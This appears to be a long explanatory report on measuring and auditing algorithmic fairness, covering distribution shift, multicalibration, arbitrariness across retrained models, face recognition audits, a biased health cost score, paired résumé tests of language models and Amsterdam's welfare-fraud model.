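A model that fits its training records well can still fail on a different population, a problem called distribution shift. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study the case where an outcome becomes more or less common within a group, but people with a given outcome have the same mix of recorded traits as before. For example, a disease might spread without any change in its symptoms.

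Error rates then stay the same, because each one describes only people with one outcome. The PPV does not, because it also depends on the base rate p:

PPV = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR),

where TPR is the true positive rate. The table applies this to a tool with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 20%, used on 1,000 people.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
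| True positives | 70 | 210 |
| False positives | 180 | 140 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| Share flagged | 25% | 35% |
| PPV | 28% | 60% |

If two groups start with a base rate of 10% and only one group's rate rises to 30%, the tool still satisfies equalized odds but no longer satisfies demographic parity or predictive parity. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful tool can meet demographic parity both before and after such a change only if the groups' base rates move in one exact proportion.

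Under the same assumption, an agency can estimate the new base rate before it learns any outcomes. If the share flagged rises from 25% to 35%, the new base rate must be (35 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 30%. The agency can then correct the scores and choose new thresholds that restore demographic parity. But new thresholds change the error rates, so by the proofs above the tool would no longer satisfy equalized odds.

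When a group's base rate changes, equalized odds continues to hold only if people with each outcome still have the same mix of recorded features. Suppose the base rate in one group rises from 10% to 30% because doctors start diagnosing mild cases, and the tool flags only 40% of these. Of every 100 people in the group, 10 have a severe case, of whom the tool flags 7, and 20 have a mild case, of whom it flags 8. The true positive rate falls from 70% to 50% in that group alone, so equalized odds no longer holds. The false positive rate can change too. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's example, it fell because police arrested more low-risk people.

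An agency that sees only a rise in flags cannot tell which of these two changes caused it. With the mild cases, the tool would flag 15 people with the disease and 14 without it out of every 100, or 29%. The formula would then give a base rate of 18% instead of the true 30%. The agency has to collect outcomes from the new population to discover the mistake.

Another kind of shift changes only each group's share of the population. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) gives the example of a model that makes positive predictions for 80% of one group and 40% of another. As the second group grows from none of the population to all of it, the overall rate of positive predictions falls from 80% to 40%, while the gap between the groups stays at 40 points. If the model met demographic parity, the overall rate would stay the same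 as the shares changed, but parity does not protect against changes within a group.

### Removing group information from internal features

Some developers try to prevent unfair treatment by removing information about group membership from a model's internal features, the numbers it calculates from the inputs before producing a score. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions. In full removal, the features have the same distribution in every group, which guarantees demographic parity. In removal within outcomes, the features have the same distribution across groups among people with the same outcome, which guarantees equalized odds.

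They tested both on five standard datasets and on two tasks, diagnosing heart and lung conditions from chest X-rays. To widen the differences in base rates, they deleted half the positive cases in one group. The table shows the resulting gaps in equalized odds, in percentage points.

| Data | Ordinary model | Full removal | Removal within outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US incomes | 28 | 40 | 8 |
| Dutch data | 5 | 31 | 3 |
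| Communities and Crime | 20 | 28 | 28 |
| Taiwanese credit | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| COMPAS | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| X-rays: oedema | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| X-rays: enlarged heart | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Full removal created a large new disparity in the Dutch data and widened existing ones in three other datasets, but it narrowed the gap in the other three rows. It also reduced concordance by 7 to 19 points on the five standard datasets, because removing information about the group also removed information about the outcome. In the X-ray tasks, other models could still partly recover the patient's group from the features. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies reported benefits because their methods also removed only part of the information.

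Removal within outcomes worked better by this measure and lowered concordance by at most 3 points. It failed on Communities and Crime, where one group had fewer than 80 records for one of the outcomes. It can also hide medically important differences. If sick patients in one group tend to have more severe disease, giving both groups' sick patients the same distribution of features makes the same feature values indicate different severities in each group.

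Parikh and colleagues also trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them on data with increasingly unequal ones. The demographic parity gap grew from 2 to 19 points with full removal, while the equalized odds gap stayed between 3 and 5 points with removal within outcomes. This agrees with Asiaee and Aryan's proof. However, Parikh and colleagues created the shift by deleting positive cases, which left the remaining cases in each outcome unchanged, and their test does not show how often real shifts do the same. They give updated diagnostic criteria as an example of a real shift, but new criteria often bring in patients with different symptoms, as with the mild cases above.

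### Subgroup auditing

Comparing only large groups can miss the people a model fits worst. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population divided equally by race and sex, and a tool that flags all Black men, all white women and nobody else. The tool passes tests of demographic parity by race and by sex because it flags half of each race and half of each sex, even though it flags every Black man and no Black women.

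Testing every combination of traits soon becomes impractical, so Kearns and colleagues turn the search into a prediction problem. To look for unequal false positive rates, an auditor can:

1. Select the people for whom the outcome did not occur.
2. Train a second model to predict, from their protected traits alone, whether the tool flagged them.
3. Treat the people for whom this model predicts a flag as a suspect subgroup, and compare their false positive rate with everyone's.

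If protected traits help to predict who gets a false alarm, some subgroup gets more than its share of false alarms. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding such subgroups is as hard as a well-known learning problem that no fast method is likely to solve in every case. Ordinary learning algorithms often do well in practice, but an audit that finds no such subgroup doesn't prove that none exists.

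Their measure multiplies the difference between the subgroup's rate and the overall rate by the subgroup's share of the population. (For false positives, it uses the share of the population that belongs to the subgroup and has Y = 0.) In the example, Black men are 25% of the population and the difference is 50 points, so the violation is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. For a subgroup with 1% of the population and the same difference, the violation would be only 0.005. This weighting stops auditors from flagging random differences in tiny subgroups, but a model can also treat a small subgroup very badly and still pass.

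Kearns and colleagues use the same search to train fairer models. One program finds the subgroup with the largest violation, and another retrains the model with a different penalty for false positives in that subgroup. After many rounds, the final tool predicts with a model chosen at random from those trained along the way. On data about 1,994 US communities, they report roughly equal false positive rates across subgroups defined by weighted combinations of 18 protected attributes, with useful accuracy. A false positive in this data is a community, not a person, wrongly predicted to have a high crime rate.

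According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 follow-up by Kearns and others found that standard methods such as reweighting and adversarial training often satisfied a metric for large groups but violated it for combinations of those groups. Developers who use the methods in the previous section therefore still need to check subgroups.

### Multicalibration, step by step

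*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to scores. A score is multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated within every subgroup on a long list. The subgroups can overlap, and each can be any set of people that a simple rule can pick out from the data, such as "women under 25 with no earlier convictions". This partly answers Hu's objection that a score calibrated by race may mean something different for women.

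Their algorithm corrects a score repeatedly:

1. Choose the list of subgroups, a minimum subgroup size and a tolerance, such as 1 percentage point. Give everyone a score of 0.5.
2. Within each subgroup, sort people by score and compare each score with the rate at which the outcome occurred.
3. Where the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift those people's scores by the difference.
4. Check every subgroup again, since a correction for one can upset another that overlaps it. Stop when none needs correcting.

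Here is an invented example with 200 defendants and four subgroups on the list: Black people, white people, men and women.

| | People | New arrests | Starting score | After correcting by race | After correcting by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 80 | 48 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Black women | 20 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| White men | 20 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| White women | 80 | 32 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

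Of the 100 Black defendants, 56 were arrested again, so the algorithm raises their scores to 0.56 and lowers white defendants' scores to 0.44. The scores are now calibrated by race but are 16 points too high for Black women. The algorithm then checks men and women separately at each score, and moves men's scores to 0.60 and women's to 0.40. When it checks by race a final time, it changes nothing, because sex accounts for all the differences in this example.

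The process must end because each correction brings the scores closer, on average, to the true probabilities. In a simpler version that checks only each subgroup's average score, each correction shifts the scores of at least a fraction γ of the population by at least α. This reduces the average squared distance from the true probabilities by at least γα². That distance is at most 1/4 at the start, so if the subgroups' true rates are known exactly, there can be at most 1/(4γα²) corrections. If γ and α are both 5%, the limit is 2,000.

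The corrections generally improve accuracy, whereas imposing balance often reduces it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration need not raise a model's mean squared error by more than six times the tolerance. This guarantee is loose, since a tolerance of 1 point (0.01) allows an increase of 0.06. In Broward County, the assumed score's error of 0.21 was only 0.04 lower than the error from giving everyone the same score.

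Small subgroups are the main limitation. In a real sample of 20 Black women, chance alone could easily produce 8 new arrests when the true rate was 56%, so the correction from 0.56 to 0.40 might make their scores worse. Estimating a rate near 40% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 370 people at each score. The number of records that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' method needs is proportional to

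log(number of subgroups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5).

A longer list therefore requires few additional records, but halving the minimum subgroup size requires about 2.8 times as many records, and halving the tolerance requires about 45 times as many. Better methods can lower these requirements, but *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) proves that in the worst case, halving the permitted error requires at least roughly eight times as many records with any method.

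Like Kearns and colleagues' measure, the standard measure of multicalibration gives small subgroups little weight, so it can hide large errors in them. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also reports the calibration error of the worst subgroup, without weighting it by subgroup size. Multicalibration protects only the subgroups that developers list. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) instead clusters people whom the model handles similarly, to find subgroups that developers did not think to include.

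### Opposite decisions from retrained models

Variance also affects individuals, even when it is the same in every group. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) used the same method to train 100 models on different random samples of the COMPAS data. All 100 made the same prediction about one person, but for another they split almost evenly between "will reoffend" and "will not". If an agency had used one of these models, the prediction for the second person would have depended on which records were in that model's training sample.

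In their main experiments, the researchers set aside some records for testing and drew 101 random samples, with replacement, from the rest. They trained a model on each sample and repeated the whole procedure for 10 different divisions of the data. They then calculated each person's self-consistency, the probability that two of the models, chosen at random, make the same prediction. If B₁ of B models flag the person and B₀ do not, this is

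1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

Self-consistency ranges from about 0.5, for an even split, to 1. Using random forests on the COMPAS data, Cooper and colleagues found that about half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. The pattern was almost identical across racial groups, so comparing groups would not have revealed the instability. In the US income data, most people were above 0.9, but predictions were less stable for men than for women. Self-consistency does not depend on recorded outcomes, so it does not measure whether predictions are right, and a model that flagged everyone would score 1.

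To reduce the instability, the researchers let the 101 models vote and made no prediction for anyone whose self-consistency was below 0.75, so at least 87 models had to agree. In a second version, each of the 101 voters was a majority vote of several models, which left fewer people without a prediction. The table shows the average error rates they report, with the gap in percentage points in brackets.

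| Data and groups | Single models | One round of voting | Two rounds of voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, false positives: non-white, white | 14.7%, 12.6% (2.1) | 11.4%, 8.4% (3.0) | 12.9%, 11.1% (1.8) |
| US incomes, false negatives: men, women | 11.6%, 5.3% (6.3) | 7.6%, 3.5% (4.1) | 10.7%, 4.9% (5.8) |
| New York mortgages, false negatives: Hispanic, other | 10.1%, 9.4% (0.7) | 3.3%, 2.2% (1.1) | 8.0%, 5.8% (2.2) |

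Cooper and colleagues' figures support the conclusion that single models vary a great deal, so a study that trains only a few can report a large disparity by luck. They do not support the paper's stronger claim that most measured unfairness vanishes once researchers account for arbitrariness. In the income data, 65% of the gap remained after one round of voting and 92% after two. In the COMPAS data, the gap grew by about two fifths with one round and shrank by a seventh with two, and both changes are small compared with the variation between runs. In the mortgage data, the gap grew both times. The remaining gaps are mostly small, but so were the average gaps between groups before any voting.

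The error rates in the table also look too low. Chen, Johansson and Sontag used random forests on the same income data and found false negative rates of 39% for men and 45% for women, compared with 12% and 5% in the table. The lower figures are close to the result of dividing missed high earners by everyone in the group instead of by the group's high earners. If Cooper and colleagues did this for COMPAS too, the usual false positive rates for single models would be roughly 28% and 21%, a gap of 7 or 8 points instead of 2. In any case, the result does not affect ProPublica's finding of a 22-point gap, which concerned the scores Broward County used, not models researchers trained later.

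Voting improved accuracy partly by making no prediction in the hardest cases. In the income data, single models were wrong about 17% of people. One round of voting reduced this to 8% among people who still got a prediction, but single models had been wrong about close to 40% of those who did not. With random forests on the COMPAS data, almost half of defendants would get no prediction after one round. A court would still have to decide what to do with them, and the gaps in the table do not include those decisions. Arbitrary predictions may also give people in any group a due process complaint.

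### From retrained models to deployed systems

Experiments like these can identify causes because researchers change one thing, such as the number of records, and train the model again. If the gap shrinks, a shortage of records was contributing to it in that dataset. The experiment does not show why the records were scarce or whether the outcomes in them were correct. More arrest records, for example, would not correct for differences in policing. Chen, Johansson and Sontag explicitly set aside biased outcomes.

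An outside auditor can measure how much more often a deployed face recognition product errs on some groups, but usually cannot retrain it to find out why. The auditor cannot tell from the error rates alone whether the cause is too few training images, an unsuitable model or poor photographs. The vendor could investigate by retraining the product with more images of those groups and testing it on people from the places where customers use it.

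## Outside audits of face recognition, health scores and language models

An outside auditor can test a finished system without knowing how it works. The auditor collects cases whose correct answers are known, runs them through the system and compares error rates across groups. ProPublica did something similar with COMPAS, using scores the county had already issued. Face recognition is well suited to this kind of test because two photos either show the same person or they do not. Health and hiring systems are harder to audit because nobody has a definitive list of who most needed care or deserved a job.

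### Face recognition, 2018 to 2026

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru drew wide attention to outside audits with *Gender Shades* (2018). They tested three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photo, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries.

| Product | Error rate, everyone | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
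| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later in 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17% for IBM. Amazon's product, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% of them. The publicity probably prompted some of the improvement. However, the second test used the same photos, so the companies may have improved less on other pictures.

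Guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests identification by running developers' algorithms on photos they have never seen. An algorithm gives each pair of photos a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person. In 2019, NIST found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

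The two errors tend to have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false negatives depend heavily on photo quality, for example on whether a dark-skinned face is underexposed. False positives differ between groups even when the photos are good, possibly because developers trained the algorithm on too few faces from some groups.

Large differences remain. In the June 2026 talk *Face Recognition*, Grother presented NIST's results for one algorithm that compared photos of men aged 20 to 35, with the same threshold for everyone.

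| Country of birth of both men | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

The threshold's nominal false positive rate was 1 in 33,000, so a buyer relying on it would have underestimated the risk to young Ghanaian men by a factor of about 20. When one man was born in Poland and the other in Ghana, the rate was about 1 in a million or lower. Most false matches are therefore between people of similar origin, and a person's risk depends on how many similar people are in the database.

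Small rates add up when an agency searches a database. NIST gives a formula for algorithms that compare the new photo with each stored one in turn, as most do. If each comparison has a false positive rate f, the chance of at least one false match among N people is

1 − (1 − f)^N.

At the rates above, searching for a man in a database of 1,000 young men from his own country would produce a false match 4% of the time if he were Polish and 48% of the time if he were Ghanaian. An agency with a large database would normally set a higher threshold to avoid this, and would then miss more true matches.

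NIST also tests database searches directly. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test with 858,098 search photos and a database of about 350,000 people from four regions. One algorithm's false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. Another algorithm's rate for every group was no more than three times its rate for Eastern European women.

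Part of these ratios comes from the makeup of the database, which held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If nearly all false matches were with women from the same region, the ratio for a single comparison would be roughly 60 for East Asian women and 50 for West African women. NIST warns that, for this reason, the search results do not carry over to other databases.

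The disparities have persisted through several generations of algorithms. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that they were still present in NIST's latest results for comparing pairs of photos. But they are smaller in the best algorithms, so they need not be so large.

The impossibility proofs do not apply when prediction is perfect. No court can come close to that when assessing risk, but a good photo usually does contain enough information to identify someone. Grother described a demonstration in which ten algorithms used photos of him taken as late as 2021 to find his 2004 portrait in a database of 12 million other people. Unequal error rates are therefore harder to excuse in face recognition than in risk assessment, and a vendor cannot blame a hundredfold disparity on the proofs.

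### The UK's police database

British police run about 25,000 face recognition searches a month, comparing pictures of suspects from sources such as security cameras and phones with more than 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. In December 2025 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, published a test of the algorithm police were using. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives the laboratory's false positive rates. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, these rates were measured at a lower setting of the system.

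| People searched for | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

Here, a false positive occurs when a search for someone who is not in the database returns somebody else. The false positive rate for Black people was almost 140 times the rate for white people. An auditor who compared only races would have missed that the rate for Black women was 25 times the rate for Black men. The rates for Black people overall, Black women and Black men are consistent only if women accounted for about 97% of the false positives among Black people.

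Group differences in error rates can depend on the threshold as well as the algorithm. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) had earlier tested a different product for the Metropolitan Police, a live face recognition system that compares passers-by with a watchlist. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a Cambridge research group, notes that the results did not vary significantly by race, age or sex at thresholds of 0.6 or above. At 0.58 and 0.56, significantly more Black people than Asian or white people had a false positive, according to a passage from the report quoted by Computer Weekly.

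The rates may have differed at the higher thresholds even though the variation there was not significant, because a strict threshold produces very few false positives to compare. Suppose a test recorded six false positives for one group and two for another of the same size. The first group's true rate might well be three times the second's, but even if the true rates were equal, chance would produce a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time.

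The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, responded to the 2025 findings by saying that it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias. To judge that claim, we would need to know how large a disparity the test behind it could have detected.

### Metrics that rank the same systems differently

Certifying a face recognition system as fair requires condensing many groups' error rates into a verdict. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, October 2026) reported research by the testing company Fime and academic partners, which compared 19 metrics under varied conditions and concluded that no single metric can do this reliably. According to Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems*, metrics can lead to different conclusions, and the right metric depends on the type of bias being assessed. Fime sells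 testing services, so it benefits if customers believe that choosing a metric takes expertise. Its conclusion is still correct, as two invented systems show. The table gives their false positives per 100,000 comparisons.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Highest ÷ lowest | Highest ÷ geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.8 |
| System B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 4 | 2.8 |

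System B looks fairer if we divide the highest rate by the lowest, because one group does unusually well under A. If we instead divide the highest rate by the geometric mean (for four groups, the fourth root of the rates multiplied together), A looks fairer because one group does unusually badly under B. Someone worried about a group being left behind has reason to prefer the second measure. Neither measure detects a system that is equally bad for everyone. A system with 20 false positives per 100,000 in all four groups would get a perfect result on both, even though three groups would be worse off than under B and the fourth would be no better off.

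NIST reports the second measure along with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality and which also favours A here. It describes both as mandated by a 2024 international standard. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes that the standard requires testers to report each group's error rates but does not prescribe a single fairness metric. Other measures combine false positives with false negatives, so their rankings also depend on how much weight each error gets. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), which also uses face recognition, proposes an index of how far metrics diverge on the same model. A buyer who saw a high value would have reason not to rely on one number, but would still have to decide which errors matter most.

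### A health score that predicted cost

Face recognition auditors know the right answer for each pair of photos, but in health care the recorded outcome can itself be a source of bias. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) audited a commercial score that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses. The tool did not use race. It predicted each patient's treatment costs for the following year, on the assumption that the patients who cost the most need the most help.

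The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one teaching hospital. They compared Black and white patients who had the same score.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

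The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so it nearly satisfied sufficiency. But Black patients at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically referred patients to the programme, had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. Blood tests and other measurements also showed they were sicker. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less, partly because they had less access to it. The tool correctly predicted that less money would be spent on them, and the hospital treated that prediction as evidence of better health.

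In an invented example, 100 Black and 100 white patients are equally sick, and 40 in each group need extra care. All of those 40 white patients have high costs, but only 20 of those 40 Black patients do, because the other 20 rarely see a doctor. A tool flags every patient with high costs and no one else.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate, measured against cost | 0% | 0% |
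| False positive rate, measured against cost | 0% | 0% |
| PPV, measured against cost | 100% | 100% |
| False negative rate, measured against need | 50% | 0% |
| Share flagged | 20% | 40% |

The tool is perfect at predicting cost and satisfies equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration on that measure, but it misses half of the Black patients it should find based on need. Of the main group metrics, only demographic parity would have shown a disparity, because it ignores the recorded outcome. An auditor would still have needed health data to rule out the possibility that fewer Black patients needed care.

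Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on enrolment by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. In this simulation, the Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers then worked with the tool's maker to change what it predicted from cost alone to a combination of health and cost. In the company's national data on 3.7 million patients, this reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84%. Choosing a better outcome to predict achieved this without separate thresholds or random changes to scores.

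Few auditors have this much access. A tester with only the scores and the bills would have concluded that the tool worked as advertised. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, since a doctor has to diagnose them. If Black patients saw doctors less often, the count may have understated how sick they were.

### Changing only the name

Auditors can avoid the problem of unreliable outcomes by using a paired test, which doesn't require outcome data. They submit applications that are identical except for a sign of the applicant's group, usually the name, and compare the responses. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan made the method famous with a study published in 2004, for which they sent about 5,000 fictitious résumés to US employers. Résumés with distinctively white names received about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. *Counterfactual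 Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) explains that the design can identify a cause because everything relevant to the job stays the same. To test an automated system, auditors submit the applications to the algorithm instead of an employer.

Large language models can screen résumés and are especially easy to test this way. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names for entry-level jobs. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, and scored Black men lower. With a fixed cutoff score for hiring, these differences would change an applicant's chance of getting the job by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

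Other designs have produced larger effects. David Rozado (2025) asked 22 models to choose the better of two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, for jobs in 70 professions. He then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview each applicant. Instructions to avoid bias worked in simple tests, but when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company and a demand to be highly selective, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of women and Black applicants.

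These figures are not directly comparable. A tiny preference can decide every case when a model has to choose between two equally good CVs, but it would rarely matter if each applicant had to reach a fixed score. The studies also disagree on which groups benefit. An and colleagues found a penalty for Black men, while Karvonen and Marks found an advantage for Black applicants. An earlier study by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) tested models that rank CVs by their similarity to a job description, and found that they favoured white names in 85% of comparisons and women's names in only 11%. The result evidently depends on the model, the instructions and the task. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so an employer would need to test its current system with its own instructions.

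Paired tests measure differences in treatment, not error rates. The applicants are fictitious, so there is no later job performance to show which recommendations were mistakes. A model can pass a paired test and still have very unequal error rates. COMPAS would have passed one that changed only the defendant's race, because race was not an input, yet its false positive rates differed widely by race. Paired tests also miss discrimination through facts they leave unchanged. If a model lowers applicants' scores for gaps in employment, changing the name on a résumé will not reveal that the penalty affects more women than men.

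A model can also pass an audit because it does its job badly. For example, a program that picked résumés at random would treat every name alike. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality" and criticises auditors for assuming that the tools they test are competent. Auditors can check competence by adding pairs of résumés that differ in a relevant qualification. If a model responds to neither the name nor the qualification, it passes only because it is useless, and every applicant has a non-comparative complaint.

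### Hiring data that looked fair

Paired tests of human employers can also show whether an algorithm trained on their decisions has learned to discriminate. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) used data from a field experiment on age discrimination in which researchers sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of comparable applicants aged about 50 or 65.

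Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict callbacks, as a company might do to automate its hiring. They then tried the common remedy of removing from the training data randomly chosen older applicants who had no callback, until both age groups had the same callback rate. Each model selected the top 16% of applicants. The researchers measured the false positive rate, here the share of applicants selected by the model among those who should not have had a callback. The table shows a random forest's rate for younger applicants minus its rate for older ones, in percentage points.

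| Training data | Measured against employers' decisions | Measured against corrected decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.8 | |
| Equal callback rates | −3.1 | 4.2 |
| Corrected decisions | | 1.7 |

When measured by the usual method, the remedy seemed to have more than closed the gap, with the model now slightly favouring older applicants, but the same model favoured younger applicants when measured against the corrected decisions. For a neural network, the corrected gap was 9.5 points, which is the source of the paper's main figure of about 10%.

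The sign changed because the employers' decisions were discriminatory. If an employer called back a weak applicant because they were young, that callback appears in the records as correct, and a model that repeats it makes no recorded error. Correcting the record turns the model's callback into a false positive for the younger group. It also moves some older applicants from those who should not have been called back to those who should.

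The corrections involve some guesswork. Because the résumés were comparable by design, the researchers knew that callback rates should be equal and therefore how many decisions to change, but not which ones. They chose these with a model that estimated how much each applicant's age had affected the chance of a callback, and they acknowledge that this could introduce new biases. The models they tested were also weak, with a concordance of 58% to 59%. The reversal is good evidence that a fairness metric can mislead when the recorded decisions are biased, but the 10% figure is a rough estimate from one dataset and one kind of model.

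### How people use a system, and on whom

An audit measures a system at a particular setting, which its users can change. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that British forces successfully lobbied to use a version of the database search known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Outsiders may not learn of such decisions for a long time. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias until the week before, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

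The system can change too. Narla describes a hypothetical lender that passes an audit at launch, then retrains its model six months later. Overall accuracy stays the same, so nobody notices that the gap between groups has grown. The example shows why a lender should repeat the audit whenever it changes the model or starts serving different customers.

People also make decisions before and after the algorithm runs. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that an unfair hiring manager can ignore the candidates a fair algorithm suggests. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, therefore audited seven stages of hiring at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that uses a commercial platform to search for and shortlist candidates. The audit covered the quality of candidates' data, the choices of agency staff, the automated matching and employers' decisions. It found that unfair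 results can arise from the way these stages interact, which a test of the model alone would miss. The agency could not have tested the model itself, because it lacked key information about how the vendor's matching worked.

Error rates also don't show how often the system is used on each group. Suppose police search for 20,000 innocent people from one group and 5,000 from another equally large group, with a false positive rate of 0.1% for both. An auditor comparing the rates would find no disparity, but the system would falsely match 20 people in the first group and 5 in the second. Accounting for who is searched can also reduce a measured disparity. In the laboratory's test of the police database, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people overall. If 80% of real searches for Black suspects were for men, the laboratory's separate rates for men and women would imply an overall rate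 of about 2.3%. To calculate the true figure, an auditor would need the police's search records as well as the algorithm.

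## Field trials with welfare applicants and defendants

An audit of an algorithm cannot show how officials will respond to its flags, so a few governments have tested their tools on live cases. In a field trial, unlike a benchmark, officials use the tool on new people, and their decisions to follow or ignore its advice affect what happens to those people. If the tool is randomly assigned to cases, researchers can attribute systematic differences between cases with and without it to its use. A trial in Wisconsin assigned cases randomly, but a pilot in Amsterdam did not.

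### Choosing welfare applications in Amsterdam

In Amsterdam, caseworkers check welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, the year the Dutch childcare benefits scandal broke, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first check. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

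The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the reporters several versions of the model, ran their tests on its confidential records, and shared only the totals. The Pulitzer Center carries their joint story, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up contributions from individual facts so that staff can see what raised or lowered a score. It used 15 facts, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. An enforcement worker then checked whether the flag was justified. If it was, a colleague investigated the application and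 a third employee decided on the benefit.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. City staff had labelled more than half of them "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they normally dealt with. The city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation.

### An equal share of needless investigations

Amsterdam chose to equalise the *false positive share*, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the total number of people in that group. The false positive rate instead divides by only the people in the group with nothing wrong. Officials chose this share because needless investigations harm people, and they wanted each group to carry the same burden. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

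Lighthouse's figures for the first version of the model show how much this choice matters. Here, Y = 1 means an application deserved investigation.

| Metric | Formula | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | P(flag) | 35% | 53% |
| False positive share | P(flag and Y = 0) | 14% | 18% |
| False positive rate | P(flag given Y = 0) | 26% | 44% |
| False discovery rate | P(Y = 0 given flag) | 40% | 33% |

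The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three metrics and Dutch applicants worse by the last. The figures imply base rates of 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, so no realistic model could have equalised all four metrics.

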